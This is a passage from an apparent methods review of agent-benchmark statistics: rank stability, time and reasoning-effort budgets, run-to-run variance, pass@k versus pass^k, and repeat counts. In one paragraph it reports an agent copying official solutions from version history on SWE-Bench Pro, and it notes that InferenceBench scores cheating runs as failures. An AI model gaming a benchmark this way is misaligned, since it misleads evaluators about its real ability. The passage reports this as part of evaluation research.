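A *tolerance margin* ignores losses below a chosen size, here 1% of the previous error. With this margin, model U passes because its loss is trivial, while V and W still fail. However, a margin also raises the chance level. With three budgets and a margin of one standard deviation of the median, a model that gains nothing from more time passes 54% of the time, up from 17% without a margin. A benchmark that uses a margin should therefore publish the chance level with it. It should also measure losses from the best earlier result, because otherwise a model could lose 0.9% at every step and always pass.

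The *marginal gain* is the improvement from one budget to the next, and we can divide it by the extra time. MiniMax-M2.1, the TML-Bench leader, had median errors of 0.06685, 0.06577 and 0.06549 on foot traffic at the three successive budgets. The first six extra minutes reduced its error by 1.6%, and the next ten by 0.4%. The curve is monotone, but the marginal gains also show that the second extension helped very little. This makes marginal gain the most useful measure in the table for choosing a budget. It should be reported with an interval, though, because a gain of 0.4% between two five-run medians could easily be luck.

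*Kendall's rank correlation*, written τ, looks at every pair of budgets:

τ = (pairs where the larger budget did better − pairs where it did worse) / all pairs

Model U did better with the larger budget in two pairs and worse in one, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Model V has the same τ despite a far larger loss, because τ uses only the order of the results.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) used this correlation to measure how steadily benchmark scores rise during a language model's training. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values, and saved 21 versions of each. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, the correlation was 0.99. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was 0.09 because the models were still close to guessing. When the models scored the text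 of each answer instead of picking a letter, the correlation rose to 0.95. The 21 versions form 210 pairs, so a few small drops hardly affect τ, whereas a single drop would make a curve fail the strict rule.

Three budgets give only three pairs, so τ can take just four values if there are no ties. Even a perfect τ of 1 happens by chance a sixth of the time, so no single three-budget curve can reach the usual 5% significance threshold. But τ has an advantage when averaged over many curves, because its expected value under pure noise is zero for any number of budgets. Based on Pinchuk's counts, the TML-Bench average is between 0.15 and 0.72 if there were no ties. The exact figure can be calculated from the medians in the benchmark's published tables.

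None of these measures shows how the spread of scores changes with the budget. *A Tale of Two Variances* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction methods did not always become more consistent when trained on more data. On a robot-arm dataset, with 50 repetitions at each of nine training-set sizes, the variance of two methods peaked at 500 examples, in the middle of the range. Extra time could also make agents' scores less consistent, for instance if agents in some runs use it to try an ambitious approach that fails. A benchmark should therefore report the spread at each budget.

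### Curves that cannot fall

TML-Bench makes separate runs for each time limit. Many longer tests instead follow a single run and plot its best score so far. This curve can't fall, because a worse later attempt doesn't replace the earlier best. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) notes this about its own 12-hour curves. The monotonicity rate of such curves is always 100% and therefore uninformative.

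The best score so far is a fair measure if the user would also get the best attempt. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of 36 research-engineering tasks in which the agent sees a score after each attempt. Returning the last attempt instead of the best lowered results by about 8 points out of 100. Without such scores, a user has to rely on the agent's choice of what to submit.

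In OWE-Bench, the agent can't see the final score, and only its last submission counts. Cole and colleagues also graded the earlier submissions and found that the last one was on average less than 2 points below the best. But on the aircraft task, some agents kept working after reaching their best design and submitted a worse one. A best-so-far curve would hide this harm from extra time, which a monotonicity rate should detect.

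A best-so-far curve can also flatten because the agents have stopped working. In AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the late flattening of the average curve to runs that had already ended. The two models that stopped earliest ranked last in gain per hour allowed, but first and second in gain per hour worked. Benchmarks should therefore report the time agents used as well as the time limit.

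### More reasoning effort

Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much text they generate to work through a problem before acting. It is a kind of budget, although it usually doesn't set a hard limit.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that more effort may not help. It covers 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In 21 of 36 comparisons between two effort levels with the same model, harness and benchmark, higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy.

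According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. This overstates the result, because the 21 cases without improvement include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, 15 or fewer improvements out of 36 would happen about 20% of the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that higher effort does harm, though it is good evidence against a large and dependable benefit. The models tested date from 2025, and the high setting gave Anthropic's models a reasoning budget of only 4,096 tokens.

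Results for newer models are more favourable on average, with many exceptions. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on forecasting world events, found that GPT 5.5's probability forecasts improved consistently with effort but levelled off at the highest settings. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on two single-answer benchmarks and two agent benchmarks. When we apply the monotonicity rule to its results, excluding the setting with no reasoning, seven of the eight models pass on AIME, a mathematics competition, meaning they never got worse with more effort. Only three pass on a corrected version of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

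If scores were ordered at random, a model with k effort levels would have a 1/k! chance of improving at every step. The models have between two and four levels, and adding up their chances gives an expected count of about one of the eight models. A count of three is higher, but not convincingly so. The AIME scores come from 300 attempts per level and the SWE-Bench Pro scores from 44, so part of the difference between seven and three is probably noise.

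Sun and colleagues also counted the tasks that a model gained and lost at each step. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. Each task had only one run per level, and a split at least this uneven happens by chance 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues therefore call such losses observed reversals and do not claim that more effort lowered the model's chance of success.

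Their study also gives a reason to distrust some scores that rise with effort. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, an agent could find the official solution in the project's version history. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both levels. Most of the apparent benefit of more reasoning probably came from copying the solution more often.

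### Longer limits in late 2026

The clearest evidence that time helps current agents comes from OWE-Bench. Cole and colleagues ran six models at eight time limits, doubling from 1/128 of the full time to all of it. Every model's average score rose at every doubling. If scores were pure noise, a single curve with eight budgets would have a one in 40,320 chance of rising every time. The table shows four of the models at five of the limits.

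| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 | Full limit | Gain from last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 2.8 |

All four curves are monotone and have a τ of 1, so only the marginal gains show how much more the two Claude models benefit from the last doubling. The order of the models also changes with the limit, and *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found the same effect with token budgets.

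These curves are smoother than TML-Bench's partly because each point averages at least 104 runs over 26 tasks, while a point in TML-Bench is the median of five runs on one task. The average curve can rise at every step even if many single-task curves do not, so a 100% rate for averages is consistent with a 57.5% rate for single competitions.

Other tests have compared only two time limits. *AutoDataBench* (2026) asks agents to write new tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for a particular model. When the limit rose from 45 to 180 minutes, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, with gains on all three sets of tasks. The paper plausibly attributes this large gain to agents needing time to run the model on their drafts and adjust them, since they can't otherwise learn how hard a draft is.

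Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, report a smaller gain on the 75 Kaggle competitions of MLE-bench. Their agent won medals in 53 competitions (70.7%) with 24 hours and 57 (76.0%) with 48 hours. They conclude that it continues to win more medals with extra time, but they ran it only once at each limit. Even if the longer run won four new medals and lost none, a split that uneven in either direction would occur by chance one time in eight if the extra time had no effect. The share of competitions in which the agent beat the median human entrant stayed at 84.0%.

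A short time limit can also affect agents unequally. In *Benchmarks as Software*, more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 were timeouts. GPT 5.4's success rate differed by 20 percentage points between harnesses at the standard limit, but a longer limit closed the gap. The lower score at the standard limit was therefore mainly due to the harness being slower.

### One long run or several short ones

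Someone with eight hours available can use them for one run, or make two four-hour runs and keep the better result. A monotone curve shows that an eight-hour run beats a single four-hour run, but it doesn't show that it beats the better of two.

Cole and colleagues compared one full-length run with two half-length runs on five tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 1,440 runs in total. From each pair of half-length runs, they kept the one that did better on the practice cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the run they kept (95% interval 4.2 to 7.2). A single half-length run scored 9.7 points below a full-length one, so choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points.

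Whether more time helps depends on where the marginal gains start to shrink. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), which used machine-learning competitions, single runs by DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 kept improving as their time limit grew. But when the total was fixed at six hours and the best of several runs was kept, making each run longer than about three hours helped little. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent training a language model to solve school mathematics problems made about 90% of its improvement in the first half of its token budget, and the remaining 11 million tokens added 2.1 points.

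*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied the same choice over a much wider range, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, with four agent systems on four benchmarks. It rated solutions on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings, as in chess. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but the gains eventually shrank. Past what the paper calls the scaling inflection point, starting a fresh session produced larger gains than continuing the old one.

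## Rank variation across tasks and across repeated runs

The last of TML-Bench's stability statistics, the rank standard deviation, measures how much a model's rank varies across the four competitions. Pinchuk ranks the ten models in each competition by their normalised scores at their best time limits, then takes the standard deviation of each model's four ranks.

Suppose a model ranks 1st, 4th, 2nd and 7th. Its mean rank is 14/4 = 3.5. The ranks differ from the mean by −2.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 3.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 21. The last step depends on the formula:

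population formula: √(21 / 4) = 2.29

sample formula: √(21 / 3) = 2.65

The population formula describes these four competitions only. The sample formula treats them as a sample from a larger set, and with four tasks its result is always 15% higher. Pinchuk doesn't state which formula the published figure uses.

To judge whether 2.65 is high, we need to know what chance would give. If a model were equally likely to take any of n places, the standard deviation of its rank would be

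√((n² − 1) / 12)

For ten models, the reference value for random ranks is √(99/12) = 2.87 with the sample formula, or about 2.49 with the population formula and four tasks. The standard deviation of the model in the example is therefore close to what random ranks would produce. Of the 10,000 possible sequences of four ranks, 48% have a standard deviation no higher than this model's.

With only four tasks, it is also hard to show that a model is consistent. About 5% of random sequences of four ranks have a population standard deviation of 0.87 or less, the value for ranks of 3, 3, 3 and 5. If all ten models were ranked at random, there would be a roughly 40% chance that at least one had a standard deviation that low.

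The reference value rises with the number of models, from 1.41 for five to 5.77 for twenty. Dividing each benchmark's rank standard deviation by its own reference value accounts for this when comparing two benchmarks.

### How a rank standard deviation can mislead

A model that comes last in every competition has a rank standard deviation of 0, the best possible value. Ranks can vary less for models whose average is near the top or bottom. With a mean rank of 2 over four tasks, the standard deviation can't exceed 1.73 on the population formula (ranks 1, 1, 1 and 5), while with a mean rank of 5.5 it can reach 4.5. Middling models therefore tend to look less consistent than very good or very bad ones.

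Ranks also depend on which other models take part. Suppose a model comes second on all four tasks, and the tester then adds three specialists that all beat it on the same two. Its ranks become 2, 5, 2 and 5, and their standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.5, although its scores haven't changed. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, showed that whether the difference between two algorithms' mean ranks is significant can also depend on which other algorithms are included. They recommend tests that use only the two algorithms' results, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins. With four tasks, however, even a model that wins all four gets a two-sided p-value of 2/16, or 0.125. It takes at least six tasks to get below 0.05.

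A model's rank can also depend on a very small difference in error. MiniMax-M2.1 had the best median on the bank task at 240 seconds, on foot traffic at every time limit and on exam scores at 1,200 seconds. It therefore ranks first, or ties for first, in three of the four competitions, and its rank standard deviation depends almost entirely on the road-accident task. The population formula would give 0.43 if it came second there and 3.03 if it came eighth. On that task, many models' errors are almost equal at the longest time limit, so a difference of less than 1% could move a model several places.

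Rounding the scores would turn such near-ties into exact ties, and the rule for ranking ties can considerably change how much a model's rank appears to vary. Suppose the model with ranks 1, 4, 2 and 7 is in a five-way tie for places 3 to 7 on the last task. If all five models get the best place, its last rank is 3 and the standard deviation of its ranks is 1.12. If they get the average place, called the *midrank*, its last rank is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.58. If an irrelevant decimal breaks the tie, its last rank could stay at 7, with a standard deviation of 2.29. Midranks are the fairest choice because they don't depend on the order in which software lists equal scores.

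### Specialists and erratic agents

If a large rank standard deviation isn't due to near-ties, the agent may be good at some tasks and bad at others, or its results may vary so much between runs that its rank on each task is partly luck. In the next table, two invented agents have the same ranks in their first runs, 1st on one task and 7th on the other.

| Agent | Task | Ranks in five repeats | Mean rank |
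|---|---|---|---|
| J | House prices | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.2 |
| J | Shop visitors | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 |
| K | House prices | 1, 6, 3, 8, 2 | 4.0 |
| K | Shop visitors | 7, 2, 5, 1, 4 | 3.8 |

J is a specialist, so a user should give it the house-price task and give the shop-visitor task to another agent. K is erratic on both tasks, so choosing between them won't help, but running K several times and keeping the best result might. A tester who ran each agent only once per task could not tell which was the specialist and which was erratic.

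With repeats, we can estimate how much of the variation is specialisation:

specialisation variance ≈ variance of the mean ranks − (average variance within a task / number of repeats)

For J this is 16.82 − 0.35/5 = 16.75, so nearly all the variation between tasks is real. For K it is 0.02 − 7.1/5, which is negative, so there is no sign of specialisation. (A negative estimate counts as zero.)

Many agent benchmarks lack the data for this calculation. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks and divided the variation in results among models, tasks, harnesses and their combinations. Repeated runs of the same combination were rare, so they could not separate run-to-run noise from the effect of a particular model and harness on a particular task. TML-Bench does have repeated runs, so a reader could bootstrap its published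 logs to see how much each model's four ranks vary by chance.

### InferenceBench: the same agent in different quarters

*InferenceBench* (2026) shows how much luck can change an agent's rank. Each agent gets two hours and one GPU to set up a language model server and make it as fast as possible. The score is the speedup over a simple reference server. A run scores 1, meaning no speedup, if the final server doesn't work or loses too much accuracy, or if the agent cheats. The benchmark runs each of 15 agents three times in each of four scenarios, for a total of 180 runs.

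Each of the three runs uses a different seed, which changes the requests sent to the server but not the kind of task, and all agents get the same three seeds. For each seed, the paper places the agents in quarters from best (1) to worst (4). An agent can count partly in one quarter and partly in another, so its position can be a fraction. *Quartile volatility* is then the distance between the agent's best and worst positions:

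volatility = highest quarter − lowest quarter, over the three seeds

An agent that stays in one quarter scores 0, and one that goes from the top quarter to the bottom scores 3.

| Scenario | Goal | Mean volatility | Median | Agents at 0.25 or less | Agents above 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short wait for the first token | 1.56 | 2.00 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| B | Fast output after that | 1.08 | 1.00 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
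| C | Many requests at once | 1.42 | 1.00 | 4 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| D | A balance of all three | 1.44 | 2.00 | 4 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

In scenario A, 8 of the 15 agents moved about two quarters or more. The mean volatility was 1.56, not far below the value of about 1.88 expected if every agent landed in a random quarter each time. A ranking from one run per agent would therefore be weak evidence of which agent is better at this task.

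Much of the movement in rank comes from failed runs, which made up 35% of the total. In scenario C, the model GLM-5 had a mean speedup of 26.4 with a standard error of 12.7. These figures are consistent with two runs with speedups of about 39 and one failure scored as 1. Either successful run would beat the best agent's average of 33.9, but the failed run would put GLM-5 near the bottom.

Here too, low volatility can reflect consistent failure. In scenario B, six agents had a mean speedup of exactly 1.00 with no spread, almost certainly because all three of each agent's runs failed. These six probably make up most of the seven agents that count as stable.

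The repeated runs also suggest that some agents seem to have a persistent problem with certain scenarios, especially B. If each run had the same 35% chance of failing, all three runs would fail in about 4% of the 60 combinations of agent and scenario, or two to three of them. The published scores suggest that this happened in ten.

Some of these failures were avoidable. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 13th, with a speedup of 2.25 over the four scenarios and only 5 valid runs out of 12. When instructed to change one setting at a time and keep the last 15 minutes for checking, it had 11 valid runs and a speedup of 8.61. The leading agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a speedup of 8.08 with the original instructions. Opus 4.7's low rank therefore reflected how it managed its work more than its ability to speed up a server.

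### Rankings that hardly move

Other studies have found very stable rankings. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) ran 11 AutoML tools on 104 tasks with time limits of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The correlation between the rankings at any two limits was above 0.96. Among the ten tools in its table of mean ranks, 42 of the 45 pairs have the same order at 5 minutes as at 60, and the two tools in each of the other three pairs are adjacent in the 60-minute ranking. One version of AutoGluon led at every limit, with a mean rank of 2.65 at 5 minutes and 2.52 at 60.

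Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest that the tools may make most of their progress in the first five minutes, or that their search methods largely determine their ranking. The rankings at 5 and 60 minutes agreed less on individual tasks.

These results are compatible with InferenceBench because they concern averages over many tasks, whereas quartile volatility compares single runs of one task. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of prediction methods on 108 data tables that contain text, provides a formula for the effect of averaging. The chance that a benchmark puts two methods in the right order is

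P = Φ(√N × Δ / ν)

N is the number of tasks, Δ is the true difference between the two methods' average scores, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The standard deviation of the score difference across tasks, ν, includes both specialisation and noise. Repeating runs on the same tasks reduces only the noise, while adding tasks averages out both.

| True difference (Δ/ν) | 1 task | 4 tasks | 27 tasks | 108 tasks |
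|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 69% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A benchmark with one task correctly ranks two agents that differ by a quarter of a standard deviation 60% of the time, and one with about a hundred tasks almost always does. If the difference is much smaller, even 108 tasks leave a 30% chance of ranking them wrongly, which is why the pairs that swap places in large benchmarks are usually adjacent in the ranking.

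*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found the same pattern when language models judged the answers of ten other models. Individual verdicts changed when the same judge repeated the test, but the resulting rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.90 to 0.98 depending on the judge. Two mid-ranked models still swapped places in 4 of 10 repeats.

A stable average ranking doesn't rule out specialisation. In STRABLE, the τ between the rankings on the third of tables with the shortest text entries and the third with the longest was 0.09. By the paper's estimates, the τ between rankings on two random sets of 27 tables should be about 0.81, so chance can't explain the difference. For someone with long text entries, the results for similar tables are a better guide than the overall ranking.

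### Changing the harness

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) used eight agent benchmarks to test whether a subset of tasks could reproduce a full benchmark's results. In one test, Ndzomga chose tasks using results from some harnesses, then used those tasks to rank agents in another harness. Spearman's rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in all five tests. The accuracy of predicted scores fell much further, from an R² of 0.90 to as low as 0.54, where 1 means perfect prediction. Rankings are more stable because a harness that raises every agent's score by ten points, for example, makes the predicted scores wrong but doesn't change the order.

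The 0.90–0.96 range is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark. The average over all the methods was 0.85 to 0.91. The subset scores and the full scores also come from the same runs, so a lucky run raises both. The correlations therefore don't show that the models would rank the same in a second set of runs or on a new harness.

Hardy and colleagues address the question of moving models between harnesses. They measure *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. For a ranking of models, the formula is

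reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

where t and h are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. M is the variance between models, T comes from models doing better on some tasks than on others, H comes from models suiting some harnesses better than others, and E is everything else, including run-to-run noise. On nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. More tasks don't help much, because H is divided only by the number of harnesses. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough, though, since each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

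Direct comparisons give mixed results on whether the harness changes model rankings. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order on research and development tasks under three harness settings, and the harness mainly affected how much their runs varied. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that the order of three older models changed with the harness. However, it used only 15 tasks, and rerunning one model-harness combination raised its score from 11 tasks to 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by only one task in three of the harnesses, so chance could easily have produced the reversals.

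The largest rank changes come from tests of language models rather than agents. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) ran 12 models under 26 configurations, which it describes as equally defensible. Switching from the reference configuration to another reversed the order of about 29% of model pairs on average.

### How many tasks a stable ranking needs

STRABLE estimates how closely a ranking from a limited number of tables would match the ranking from an unlimited number of similar ones. The expected τ is 0.863 with 27 tables, 0.903 with 54 and 0.931 with 108, so the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from about 7% to 5% and then 3.5%. Each doubling removes only about 30% of the remaining errors, because the pairs with the closest scores need the most tables to order correctly.

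No single number of tasks is enough for all agent benchmarks. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) checked how many tasks from completed benchmarks would have been enough to decide which of two agents was better. "Enough" meant an error rate of at most 5%, fair coverage of the different groups of tasks, and no more than a quarter of the comparisons left undecided.

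| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench | 278 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% |

On the two SWE-bench versions, the main obstacle was undecided comparisons rather than wrong decisions. Huang needed 55% of SWE-bench Lite's tasks when asking only whether one agent led by more than five percentage points.

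Even a complete benchmark may be too small to rank the entries near the top of a leaderboard. A second paper by Huang (2026), *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the ten highest-scoring entries on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 45 pairs they form, 39 were too close to rank. Two of the top entries scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks out of 500.

Rankings depend on which tasks are used as well as how many. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't affect the ranking. Ndzomga therefore recommends keeping only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks, and the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.93 and 0.95. The method failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were in that range.

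Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would also raise the reliability of a general model ranking, from about 0.44 to 0.75. Adding more competitions of the same kind to TML-Bench would make its ranking more reliable for predictions from data tables, but would not show whether the order holds for other work.

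## Ten repeats of a software benchmark: how often an agent succeeds every time

An IQR is of little use when runs only pass or fail, but repeated runs can still show how often an agent solves the same task and how much a benchmark's overall score varies by chance. Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm measured both with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified.

The researchers tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. Each of these 12 combinations completed ten *repeats*, where a repeat is one attempt at all 500 tasks.

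### How far the total score moves

The share of tasks solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over the ten repeats, depending on the combination. The table gives the mean for six combinations, with the lowest and highest repeats in brackets.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym | 23.9% (21.4–26.4) | 22.3% (19.8–25.2) |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% (31.6–37.0) | 19.2% (17.0–21.6) |
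| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% (61.8–65.0) | 63.8% (60.6–66.6) |

Devstral-2 with random sampling switched off had the widest range, 6.0 points. A researcher who ran that agent once before and once after a change that had no effect could have reported a six-point improvement. The standard deviation, which doesn't tend to grow with the number of repeats, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

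Setting the temperature to zero did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six model-harness pairs, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's score in R2E-Gym by 44%.

### Two runs that part at one word

The first difference between two runs can be small. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change Django, a framework for building websites, so that a program can loop directly over the pages of a long list. It attempted the task twice in nano-agent at temperature zero, and the first 93 tokens of both attempts were identical. One run then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

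In the run that began with "search", the agent assumed where the code was and looked in a single file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. In the run that began with "check", the agent searched a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues describe the early difference as cascading into opposite outcomes. That is plausible, but one pair of runs can't establish it, because the later tokens could also have differed by chance. Testing it would require fixing each of the two openings and running both versions many times. The evidence that runs diverge early is much stronger. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the first difference appeared at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero.

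### At least one success, or nothing but successes

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs solves a task, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k do. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas consider every possible set of k runs out of the m. For pass@k they count the sets with at least one success, and for pass^k the sets with no failure.

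Suppose an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 21/252, or 8%. Only three runs failed, so every set of five includes at least one success, and pass@5 is 100%.

| k | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 93% | 47% |
| 3 | 99% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 8% |

A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the kth power, giving 0.7⁵ = 17% for the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that this overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, its true pass^5 is 16.8%, but the simpler method applied to ten runs gives 24.0% on average. The formula with combinations is right on average, but its estimate for a single task is very rough, with a standard deviation of 21 points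 in this example. It becomes useful when averaged over many tasks. Ten passes out of ten give a pass^k of 100% for every k, even though the true failure rate could be as high as 26%.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, which is false if an agent can read notes from its earlier attempts. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark design that has no results yet, therefore gives each run a new session, workspace and memory store by default. Ten runs with shared memory would measure learning as well as consistency.

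### Same average, different reliability

DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature, solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. The next table compares it with two imaginary agents that have the same average.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same 34.4% chance on every task | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
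| Always solves 34.4% of tasks, never the rest | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

The agents differ only in how their successes are spread over the tasks. The agent in the first row would be most useful to someone who can check each result, for example with a good set of software tests, and keep trying until one passes. Someone who lets an agent work unattended would prefer the one in the last row. The average must therefore use each task's pass^k. Raising the benchmark's average score to the fifth power would give DeepSWE-preview 0.5% instead of 15.5%.

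A higher pass^k can simply mean a more capable agent, because pass^k depends on the average success rate as well as on how evenly successes are spread across tasks. Outcome consistency is meant to separate these two effects by measuring how close an agent comes to always passing or always failing the same task.

Devstral-2 gains 24.9 points from pass@1 to pass@5 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero. The paper's introduction wrongly gives this gain as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. The largest gap between the best case (pass@5) and the worst case (pass^5) is at least 37.4 points, the figure for DeepSWE-preview.

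Training can raise pass@1 without adding much to what an agent can solve. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on simulated business tasks. The trained version's average score was higher in all five areas, including by 14.5 points in banking support. At pass@5 the two versions no longer differed significantly, and at pass@20 they were almost the same. Training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time.

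### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

DeepSWE-preview's gap of 37.4 points means that about 187 of the 500 tasks had both a pass and a failure in an average set of five runs. Yet the standard deviation of the total was only 1.5 points, or 7.5 tasks, because tasks that switched from fail to pass largely offset those that switched from pass to fail.

If outcomes on different tasks are independent, two repeats disagree on a share of tasks equal to about 2Ns², where N is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the overall success rate. For DeepSWE-preview this is 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5%, or about 110 tasks. The number of tasks solved would typically differ by only about ten between the two repeats.

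*AgentLens* (2026) found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Five repeats with the model GLM-5.1 gave an overall quality score of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed formal verification every time, one failed every time, and 16 passed in some repeats and failed in others. A developer who relied on any of those 16 would not learn about this inconsistency from the overall score.

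Current models are also inconsistent on hard tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five runs per task for each of five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, and treated the earliest run as the recorded result. In 68 of the 180 recorded passes, the agent failed at least one of its other runs on the same task. This happened in 21 of 43 passes for Claude Fable 5.1 and 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5.

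Sediqin and colleagues also report that a recorded pass was usually the agent's better run, and that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, a recorded failure was usually its worse run. Selection alone would produce this pattern, because a task with mixed outcomes is recorded as a pass only if its first run succeeds, so the pattern isn't evidence that benchmark scores are too high overall. On Agents' Last Exam, 18–46% of tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the agent, but the improvements and declines nearly cancelled out.

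The label "unstable" is uncertain with five runs. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time has a 41% chance of producing at least one success and one failure in those runs. In two tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Agents' Last Exam, 25% of 87 tasks changed outcome in one test, and 46% of a 50-task subset did in the other.

### How many repeats a comparison needs

A *power analysis* estimates how much data a test needs to detect a real difference. Bjarnason and colleagues use

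repeats per agent ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference between two agents and σ is the standard deviation of their scores over repeats. For a 5% significance threshold z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference z₂ is 0.84. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, the result is 2 × (2.80 × 0.75)² = 8.8, so each agent needs nine repeats.

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
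|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

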